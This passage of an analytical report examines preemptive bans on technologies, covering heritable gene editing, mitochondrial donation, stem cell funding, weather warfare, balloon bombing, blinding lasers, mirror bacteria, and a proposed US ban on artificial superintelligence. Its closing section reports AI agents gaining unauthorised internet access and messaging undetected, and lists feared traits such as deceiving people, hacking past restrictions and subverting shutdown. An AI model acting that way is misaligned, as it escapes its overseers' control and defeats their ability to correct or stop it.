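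Egli concluded that nobody could currently use the technique safely to have a child. His co-author Stepan Jerabek said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the team wanted to understand how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way to genetically modify them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge also used base editing in 2026, to study a gene that embryos need in order to develop. British law would not allow them to use the technique for a pregnancy.

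Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, said of the June results, "The cat's out of the bag" (Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). Jerabek and colleagues' next experiments will address the remaining problems. They think that editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the egg copies its chromosomes, could prevent mosaicism. They also plan to edit embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics normally test them. A clinic could then edit only the embryos that had inherited a disease, but the editor would have to reach every cell that mattered. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos and predicts their risk of disease, will support this work, according to Zimmer.

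### Companies

In May 2025 Greely thought heritable editing was unlikely to reach clinics soon because it had no good medical use, faced political resistance and offered little money. Investors soon cast doubt on the last of these reasons. By the end of the year, journalists had identified three American start-ups interested in editing embryos intended for pregnancy: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics.

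Preventive says it wants to find out whether newer tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in it. Bootstrap Bio asks on its website why only the smart should "have access to smart genes". Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. Origin says it will work only in the United States and obey the law. It also hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

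The medical market for heritable gene editing is small because most couples at risk can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Testing fails only when every embryo will inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve such couples, across 19 single-gene disorders. India may have up to 200 couples who would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands whose children would all inherit sickle cell mutations. Few of these couples could easily pay for IVF and gene editing.

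Some entrepreneurs have concluded that the real demand is for enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry showed a slide that read "Only for Enhancement" to describe heritable editing, and told the audience that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the host organisation, hopes that a more intelligent generation could help humanity survive AI. Experts doubt that editing would raise intelligence much, because it depends on many genes and on upbringing, but this may not discourage customers. The Council of Europe's drafters feared enhancement more than any other use, and it could be more profitable than treating rare diseases.

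People in the field also give very different timelines. Berry thought a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, and He Jiankui had already implanted some in 2018. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. The three gene therapy organisations said it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks fully. The timelines differ partly because Berry was estimating when someone could do it, Amato when doctors reasonably might, and the organisations when the risks would be well understood.

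The companies have responded to the American ban by campaigning to change it or by looking abroad. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the Aderholt Amendment and the limit on federal research money. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has discussed gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. So the ban constrains these companies, but it may send the work to places with weaker oversight.

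### From "impossible" to "not yet safe"

Before anyone could edit an embryo accurately, the bans denied would-be parents nothing they could otherwise have had, and lawmakers had little reason to say what would justify lifting them. Some rules now imply that heritable editing may be allowed later. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved it from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Under China's guidelines of July 2024, clinical research is not allowed "currently", but the authorities could consider it once scientists have resolved the safety problems and society broadly agrees.

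Under rules like these, debate shifts from whether heritable gene editing can be done to how much evidence is enough. Experiments on animals and discarded embryos can rule out a bad technique, but they can't show that an edited child will grow up healthy. The first births would therefore be an experiment on people who could not consent. Britain's regulator could not approve heritable editing without a change in the law. The US Food and Drug Administration cannot even consider a proposal, which makes it difficult for the agency to tell companies what evidence it would want.

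The effect of better tools on a ban depends on why lawmakers adopted it. Each reduction in mosaicism weakens the case for a ban based on safety. It does not address the fear behind Article 13, that parents will choose their children's traits, and may strengthen that fear, because parents are more likely to pay for chosen traits when the procedure is reliable. The Council of Europe could therefore keep its ban in 2022 without claiming that editing would always be dangerous.

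Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American provision had "held a line" and given people time to decide whether the ban should be permanent. He thought those discussions were far from finished and that scientists had become less interested in them. The World Health Organization published a framework for governing human gene editing in 2021 and recommended a review within three years, but by the end of 2025 it had published no assessment, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

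## What did these bans cost research?

Measuring how much a ban hindered research requires an estimate of what scientists would have done without it. Comparing output before and after the ban can mislead badly, because a young field may keep growing even if the law has halved its growth rate, and an old one may shrink for unrelated reasons. A better method is to compare the field with a similar one that the law did not affect, on the assumption that both would otherwise have developed in the same way.

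Research can be lost in several ways. A law may forbid it, as German law forbids scientists to derive new stem cells from human embryos. A government may leave the work legal but refuse to pay for it. Scientists may take a project to a country with looser rules, so their own country loses the research but the world may not. They may also drop legal work because it has become too much trouble. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego studied how embryonic stem cells turn into brain cells. He told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field because federal rules meant raising private money and setting up a separate laboratory. Counting papers would not show whether research was lost to a decision like his or to a refused grant.

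### The limits on stem cell funding

Gage was working under a policy that President Bush announced in August 2001. Three years earlier, James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any cell type in the body. Scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. Bush's policy allowed federal money for research on stem cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. It did not limit private or state money.

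Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, which a government report had identified as important. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. Scientists in the United States had pioneered both fields in 1998. Laboratories did not usually work on both, so limits on stem cell research were unlikely to push scientists into RNA interference.

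They then compared the change in the ratio of American to foreign papers in stem cell research with the change in RNA interference. If the ratio had halved in stem cell research but stayed level in RNA interference, they would have put the American shortfall at 50 per cent. They found a shortfall of 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

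The recovery was uneven. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and over the whole period their output fell by about 33 per cent, compared with 46 per cent at other institutions. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. State governments also began to fund the research, but the first to pay for projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005, after the recovery had started.

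Part of the loss may have come from uncertainty about the policy rather than the policy itself. American output was already 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, although Bush did not announce his decision until August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues point to the months after his election, when the government put grant applications on hold and nobody knew what it would allow.

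Foreign research is also an imperfect baseline. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said that American reluctance had made the field more attractive to enter. If other countries invested more because the United States held back, comparing American output with theirs would overstate how many papers the United States lost.

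Vakili and colleagues found no significant overall loss. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, and American scientists had a 34 per cent share, the same as in RNA interference. This can be reconciled with the earlier study because only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe fall in those years would hardly affect the total. Both teams found an early lag followed by a recovery. Neither could tell whether the lag delayed discoveries that would have changed the later research.

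Outright legal limits seem to have had a larger effect. In ten countries where law or custom held back research on human embryonic stem cells, including Germany, Italy and Japan, scientists produced only 11 per cent of papers in that field, compared with 28 per cent of other stem cell papers and 25 per cent of those on RNA interference. Some of that gap may reflect the public opposition behind the laws, which would have discouraged scientists anyway. Some of the work probably moved to permissive countries, since American stem cell researchers teamed up with colleagues there 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields.

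Bush's policy limited funding for work related to cloning but did not ban cloning, so these figures offer only an analogy for a cloning ban's effect on research. A criminal ban could hinder research more, because universities could not turn to private donors to fund illegal work. But a law that bans only reproductive cloning leaves scientists free to study cloned embryos and might hinder them very little. The ten restrictive countries are probably a better guide to the effects of laws that also ban research cloning.

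### Mitochondrial donation

The Aderholt Amendment, the American budget provision against heritable gene editing, also blocks mitochondrial donation, although the treatment edits no genes. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They contain 37 genes, separate from those in the nucleus, that children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes cause disease in about one in 5,000 births and can lead to blindness and fatal heart disease.

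A cell has many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and a woman may carry both healthy and faulty ones. The proportion of faulty copies then varies from egg to egg, so a clinic can test her embryos and choose one with few of them. This doesn't help a woman whose copies are all faulty, and it rarely helps one with a very high proportion of faulty copies.

A clinic in Newcastle offers these women pronuclear transfer, a form of mitochondrial donation. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, describe the procedure:

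1. The clinic injects sperm into the patient's egg and into an egg from a healthy donor.
2. Eight to 13 hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, one holding the mother's chromosomes and the other the father's. An embryologist removes both from the donor's egg.
3. The embryologist moves the patient's two pronuclei into the emptied egg, using material from a virus to fuse them with it.
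4. The embryo grows for five or six days before the clinic transfers it to the womb or freezes it.

The child inherits chromosomes from the intended parents and nearly all of its mitochondria from the donor.

The American provision covers any embryo deliberately created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification, with or without an editing tool. Donated mitochondria bring the donor's DNA into the embryo, and a girl born from that embryo could pass it to her children. American doctors therefore cannot legally begin a trial of mitochondrial donation, however good the evidence from the laboratory or from abroad.

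Britain also had to change its law, but in 2015 Parliament made an exception only for mitochondrial donation and kept the ban on editing embryos for pregnancy. According to Progress Educational Trust, the regulator approved the technique for "cautious clinical use" in 2016 and gave Newcastle the first licence in 2017. It decides each case individually and approves treatment only when the family has no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child. The regulator had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025, according to its statement on the first results (HFEA, 2025).

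The clinic published its first detailed results that month. Of 22 women whose eggs it had tried to fertilise for the procedure, eight became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and one was still pregnant. A standard blood test detected no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the babies. In the other three, 5, 12 and 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty, which doctors consider too low to cause disease.

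*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight children born after mitochondrial donation were healthy at birth and were developing normally. One later developed an abnormal heart rhythm and high levels of fat in the blood, which responded to treatment. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away on its own. There are too few children to tell whether the procedure contributed to either problem.

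The faulty DNA could also increase as a child grows. Some of the mother's mitochondria always travel with the pronuclei, and in an earlier trial of a similar technique for infertility, 40 to 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in one of six babies came from the mother. Hyslop and colleagues therefore describe mitochondrial donation as a way to reduce risk, not a guarantee. Their British licence was permissive, but the rules still limited what they could learn by preventing them from testing embryos meant for treatment to see how much faulty DNA remained.

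The United States has about five times as many people as Britain. As a rough guide to scale, some 40 children might have been born there by mid-2025 if it had run a similar programme with similar demand. Many of the women could have used a donor's egg or adopted, but they lost the chance of a healthy child genetically related to them. Wellcome's Beth Thompson, in *Mitochondrial donation*, credits policy that "keeps pace with science", but the British programme also had public money from the National Health Service, which an American clinic might not have had.

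Clinics in other countries are using the technique with much less oversight. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026) summarises an investigation by Nature into clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas that market it to women whose eggs have deteriorated with age. One in Kyiv charges from $7,400. The evidence that the technique treats infertility is very thin. A 2023 study reported births to six of 25 participants, a 2019 study reported one birth among 30, and neither had a control group. Doctors worry that many of the resulting children receive no long-term monitoring. A country that bans the technique prevents its own doctors from running the trials that would show whether it is safe, while its citizens can still visit clinics abroad.

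### Weather research after ENMOD

Funding fell most steeply for weather modification research. American federal spending on it peaked at nearly $19 million a year in the mid-1970s, according to *The fall of the science of weather modification by cloud seeding* (Cotton and Pielke, 2012). By 1999 it was below $500,000, a drop of about 99 per cent after inflation.

ENMOD probably did not cause the decline in weather modification research. It opened for signature in 1977, close to the research peak, but it protects peaceful work, and the decline was slow. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states, had studied weather modification since the 1960s. Weather Modification History's *The Weather Damage Modification Program (WDMP)* dates the sharp decline in the Bureau's research to the late 1980s and 1990s. Another federal programme spent $2 million to $3 million a year on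 research alongside state cloud seeding until 1995. Congress then gave the Bureau $2 million a year for a new programme in 2002 and 2003, and nothing in 2004. The treaty's requirements did not change in any of those years.

Disappointing results are a more likely cause. *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003), a National Research Council review for the federal weather agency, found "still no convincing scientific proof" that deliberate weather modification worked. Some trials showed strong signs of an effect, but researchers had not tested whether these were statistically significant or repeatable.

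However, the results had already been ambiguous for 25 years when spending peaked, so they don't explain why Congress lost patience when it did. The shortage of money may also help explain the lack of proof, since detecting a small increase in rain requires long and expensive trials. Cotton, Marler and colleagues (2004), replying for the Weather Modification Association, called the panel's report very disappointing and complained that it barely covered winter seeding over mountains. The association represents people who work in the field and stood to gain from a more favourable verdict, but the panel could still have overlooked the best evidence.

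Public distrust is harder to test. The seeding over Indochina was public knowledge by 1974, yet research spending stayed high for several more years. Distrust should also have threatened cloud seeding at least as much as research on it, but several states continued their seeding programmes while federal research shrank. Weak results therefore seem the best of the three explanations, though mostly because the timing fits the other two poorly. ENMOD may still have made the subject less interesting to the military. Comparing American spending with that of France, which never joined the treaty, could help test this.

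### Work that limits protected or redirected

A clear limit can also help related research, by reassuring the public or by giving scientists a reason to look for another method. The usual example is Britain, where scientists may study human embryos under licence for up to 14 days. Vakili and colleagues found that British scientists produced 8 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 6 per cent in the two comparison fields, so strict licensing evidently did not stop scientists from doing this work there. But Israel and Singapore each produced 4 per cent of the stem cell papers, compared with 1 per cent in the other fields. Permission to do the research may explain the higher shares in all three countries, whether or not a limit reassured the public.

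The 14-day limit hardly restricted research at first. As the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days when Britain adopted it. Scientists began asking for an extension once they thought they could pass the limit, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has now recommended 30 days. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, says that scientists need to study these later stages to understand miscarriage and congenital conditions. A preemptive limit can therefore seem harmless to research for decades, then block useful work once scientists develop the capability.

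Bush's policy may have helped research on stem cells that don't come from embryos. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* judged this likely because the policy brought such research more federal money. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave like embryonic stem cells, and the next year his team and Thomson's each did the same with human cells. Japan and the United States both restricted embryo research in some way, which fits the idea that limits spur invention. But the new cells were also attractive because doctors could make them from a patient's own body, and Yamanaka relied on what scientists had learned from embryonic stem cells.

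The publication data give little sign that American scientists switched in large numbers to research on adult and animal stem cells. Such a switch should have raised the American share of this research, but Furman and colleagues found that the American share of papers building on earlier work of this kind fell from 2003 onward. A few laboratories may still have changed direction, and a single breakthrough can matter more than a country's share of papers.

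| Ban | Type of cost | Size, where known | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather warfare | Loss of funding for civilian research | Federal spending fell from nearly $19 million a year in the mid-1970s to under $500,000 in 1999 | Good for the fall itself; weak for any link to ENMOD |
| Reproductive cloning | Unmeasured; the nearest analogy is the loss of federal funding for stem cell research | Furman and colleagues put the American shortfall at 59 per cent in 2002–03 and 29 per cent in 2004–07 | Fairly good for stem cells, though Vakili and colleagues found no significant loss over the decade; indirect for cloning |
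| Heritable gene editing | Direct block on American trials, including trials of mitochondrial donation | Eight births reported in Britain by July 2025; perhaps 40 in the United States at the same rate | Strong that the provision blocks trials; weak for the number of births |

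## Why did some early bans last and others lapse?

Nobody has used a hurricane as a weapon, before or since the ENMOD treaty came into force. A weapon that does not work would go unused even without a treaty, so its absence from war is weak evidence that the treaty worked.

Non-use is only weak evidence that a ban worked, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a capability has a 20 per cent chance of being workable and that, if it is workable, someone uses it half the time unless an effective ban prevents all use. Without an effective ban, the chance of non-use is 90 per cent (80 per cent because the capability doesn't work, plus half of the remaining 20 per cent). With an effective ban, it is 100 per cent. Someone who at first thought the ban equally likely to be effective or useless should, after seeing no use, raise the chance that it was effective from 50 per cent to about 53.

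If everybody knew that the capability worked, the same observation would raise the figure to 67 per cent. Bans on things that people could plainly build and wanted to use are therefore the most informative, but governments prefer to ban things they do not want. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree because some powerful countries thought they already had more effective weapons. He adds that nobody can be very sure which biological weapons states would have built without the treaty, although he suspects that some leaders would have used them to intimidate their rivals and their own people.

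The calculation treats the 20 per cent as fixed, but a ban that stops research may be why the technology never works. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. The actual reasons were often cost, political infighting, fear of the risks or treaty commitments. For example, states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, although the bomb had been known to work since 1945.

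It is easy to give a treaty too much credit. In his list, Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era, but those programmes had stopped years before ENMOD.

The problem shrinks if we count only cases in which somebody had a strong reason to go ahead. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider not building it, instead of only trying to build a safer one first. Her group collects precedents in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and has investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that such trials could have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the COVID-19 pandemic and saved 100,000 to a million lives.

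Cases where somebody gave up something valuable are better evidence of restraint than an unused weapon. But the estimated value of geoengineering, in the trillions of dollars a year, depends on the technique working, and opponents have held back the experiments that would test whether it does. The list of such cases includes human genetic engineering as a plausible example that the group has not yet investigated.

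### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons. The balloons of the time were very inaccurate, but delegates expected steerable ones soon, so they set the ban to expire after five years. France, Germany, Italy and Russia ratified the declaration. Britain refused, and Lord Wolseley encouraged its armed forces to explore dropping bombs from balloons, since better weapons could make up for a small army.

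By the second conference in 1907, the declaration had expired and several governments had changed their minds. Britain now supported a ban because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. France and Germany had made progress in aeronautics and no longer wanted one. The conference adopted a renewal, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it (Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya. The renewal is technically still in force because governments agreed it would last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met.

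The balloon ban lapsed before the major powers had a chance to break it. When Germany bombed the Belgian city of Liège from an airship in 1914, the first Hague declaration had expired and Germany had not ratified the second. Another Hague rule protected undefended towns from bombardment, but Liège was ringed with forts. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, write that Germany bombed the city "despite" the Hague prohibitions, which makes it sound as though Germany broke the balloon ban.

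The ban on bombing from the air also lapsed before anyone had shown that such bombing was much use. Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain during the First World War killed about 1,400 people and achieved little militarily. So the governments that declined to renew the ban were acting on what they expected aircraft to do. A ban on an unproven capability may weaken as soon as powerful governments begin to expect the capability to work.

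### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers. Most governments knew little about them and thought they were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which took up the campaign, compared the lasers with the gas that had blinded men in the First World War. In early 1995 sellers advertised two types of laser weapon for use against people. The US Department of Defense, which had opposed a ban, cancelled its research programme and changed its position. States adopted a protocol against blinding lasers on 13 October 1995, before any army had deployed them.

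The protocol prohibits only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or briefly dazzle an enemy. Watts cites reports that the US Army was developing at least ten laser systems when states negotiated the protocol, but these systems seem to have been meant mainly for disabling optical sensors. The army could therefore accept the ban and keep most of what it wanted.

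Many armed forces could build a blinding laser, yet Scharre and Lamberth report that none has fielded one. This is much better evidence that a ban worked than the absence of artificial hurricanes, because nobody doubts that a laser can blind. It is still not very strong evidence, because armies may not have wanted the weapon much, since a soldier blinded for ten minutes is nearly as easy to defeat as one blinded permanently. If the chance of use without a ban was only one in five, three decades of non-use would raise confidence that the ban worked from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent.

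### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all of these molecules were reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both rely largely on the shape of a bacterium's molecules to recognise and destroy it, so a mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory might spread with little to stop it.

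In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal Science. They said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts. Some had previously worked towards mirror life. The group did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

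Nobody has built a mirror bacterium as of 2026. The scientists who warned against building one thought it would take at least a decade, so none would be expected yet even without their warning. Their appeal is also voluntary, and it has not yet been tested by a laboratory that was ready to proceed.

The closest precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on rules for gene-splicing after a voluntary pause. They matched containment to each experiment's estimated risk and deferred the most dangerous experiments, and other work soon resumed. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, attributes part of their success to the field being small enough for one meeting to hold most of the world's leading researchers, and to almost all the biologists working at public institutions. The number of scientists who could build a mirror cell is also small, but this could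 change if companies see a cheap way to produce mirror drugs.

### What makes a ban last

Watts considers effectiveness the most important influence on whether states will accept limits on a weapon. He distinguishes weapons that can win a war from those that can reach otherwise unreachable enemies. Aircraft belonged to the second group. Before 1911, an army had to fight its way to a distant city or bring up artillery, whereas a bomber could fly over the defenders. He therefore expects new ways of delivering weapons to be hard to regulate. Trager similarly argues that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

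When a weapon's feasibility is disputed, states find it easier to renounce because their forces do not yet depend on it, but they may refuse because it could turn out to be valuable. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts predicted that states would not soon agree to specific rules on weapons that choose their own targets, largely because nobody knew how effective such weapons would be.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that bans can work even on useful weapons, because states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they find it. Gas has military value because the mere threat of it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot, yet most states have given it up. Watts interprets the same ban partly as a sign that gas was not effective enough to keep. Both explanations fit the facts, so the inference problem arises here too.

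Even a useful weapon can be easy to give up if there is a substitute. The 1899 conference restricted three new technologies: bombs dropped from balloons, shells that spread poison gas, and bullets that expand inside the body. Only the ban on expanding bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield. Police forces use these bullets widely because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. But an army without them still has ordinary bullets, which do almost the same job, whereas aircraft had no comparable substitute.

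A clear rule helps a ban last because enemies can recognise it without negotiating. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from using gas against each other, and at first they also tried to avoid bombing civilians. The ban on gas was simple, but a rule that allowed bombs on a factory and not on the houses next to it was much harder to follow with the inaccurate bombs of the time. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and soon both sides were deliberately bombing cities. Each believed it was retaliating against the other, though neither had found it advantageous to abandon the rule.

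Lawmakers struggle to write a clear ban on a technology that does not exist yet. The 1899 ban on gas applied only to projectiles, so Germany released its gas from canisters in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a preemptive ban should describe what a weapon is intended to do, as the laser protocol does, rather than its technical details. However, a weapon's intended use is harder to verify than its physical design.

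Moral revulsion also matters, although it isn't always consistent. The law allows killing a soldier, and it is not obvious why blinding him is worse. Scharre and Lamberth find that revulsion tends to build on earlier prohibitions. Ancient rules against poison prepared the way for the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and campaigners against blinding lasers invoked the memory of poison gas.

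A ban is easier to keep when few actors have to agree to it. The United States and the Soviet Union made several arms agreements during the Cold War despite their hostility, but some collapsed later, when each had to worry about other countries' missiles. Maas adds that technological restraint also seems to have been easier when a single institution controlled the work, and when the path to a finished product was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell on the way.

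Finally, people can respond to violations only if they can see them. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime, armies follow the rules because they fear retaliation, not legal consequences. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. This part of the theory does not apply well to cloning and gene editing, because no government would retaliate in kind. These bans depend instead on prosecutors, licensing bodies and professional disgrace, which can also deter people, but only if violations are discovered.

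### The six cases compared

In the table, "yes" means a condition was present and should have helped the ban last. The scores are rough judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | Low value | Substitutes | Clear line | Moral revulsion | Few capable actors | Visible violations | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather warfare | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Kept, but hardly tested |
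| Reproductive cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No verified breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Partly | Yes, for most couples | Partly | Partly | No | No | One known breach; bans remain |
| Bombs from balloons | Yes in 1899, no by 1907 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Lapsed |
| Blinding lasers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Kept |
| Mirror bacteria | Partly | Yes, for making mirror molecules | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Voluntary and untested |

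The availability of substitutes best distinguishes the bans that lasted from the one that lapsed. The four lasting bans all left people another way to get most of what they wanted, but the balloon ban did not. The value of the banned technology distinguishes the cases almost as well, but the two conditions overlap, since a weapon is worth less to an army that has a good alternative.

The balloon ban lapsed when the main powers declined to renew their promise, even though it drew a clear line and anyone could see a bomb fall from an airship. Clear lines and visible violations may matter more for whether people break a ban that is still in force. He Jiankui, for instance, was caught only because he announced his work. China kept its ban after he broke it, so a ban can survive a violation.

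The comparison also suggests that the bans on heritable gene editing could weaken if editing could reliably add traits that parents wanted but did not carry the genes for. Embryo testing can only select among the parents' own genes, so it would no longer be a substitute, and the commercial value of editing would rise. The balloon ban lost its support under similar conditions.

Six cases cannot establish any of this. Excluding mirror bacteria, an untested case, four bans lasted and one lapsed. If a condition had nothing to do with durability and each ban had an even chance of meeting it, the probability that all four lasting bans would meet it and the lapsed one would not would be one in 32. With six such conditions, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly by luck is about 17 per cent. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because anyone who scores the cases already knows how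 they turned out.

Watts warns that his theory covers only a weapon's technical characteristics, and that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may matter more. For example, the balloon ban was the only one of the six with a short sunset clause and the only one to lapse, so the expiry date could explain the lapse as well as the lack of a substitute does. The declarations on gas and expanding bullets from the same conference had no expiry date, yet the gas ban failed and the bullet ban held. This suggests that the date was not decisive, but these are only two more cases.

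The six cases are not a random sample either. In his newsletter essay *No True Scotland*, Maas asks how people can use historical cases without setting up their argument so that no evidence could prove it wrong. A larger sample, chosen before anyone looked at the results, would help. Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper investigation. Someone who picked a different six from that list might well find that another condition mattered most.

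## How can a law define an AI capability that no one has seen?

Germany got round the 1899 ban on gas shells by releasing gas from canisters, and a British court ruled that the legal definition of an embryo did not cover a cloned one, though that ruling was later overturned. Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence know even less about what they need to define, because nobody has seen it.

Lawmakers could define an unseen capability by the outcome they fear, which is AI that surpasses people, or by precursor traits that might lead to it. They could also limit an input, such as the computing power used in training, or set a maximum score on an agreed test. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, combines the first three approaches: outcome, precursor traits and computing power. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a limit based on measured performance.

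### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first well-known US politician to propose outlawing superintelligence altogether.

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the term covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar. It covered systems that "match or exceed"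 human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals people at hundreds of tasks but is worse than them at most others might meet the earlier definition and not the later one.

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system, including for use inside a company, that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Between them, Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) name five: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors gave in September as an example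 of a dangerous ability they would ban.

A separate moratorium would apply to work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its end would therefore depend on the government's readiness, not on a scientific finding that AI is safe. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it quickly with weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release.

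People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", in which the government dissolves them. Del Schlangen notes in Reason that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, they say that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained access to the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. They also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and complain that none of the companies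 has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

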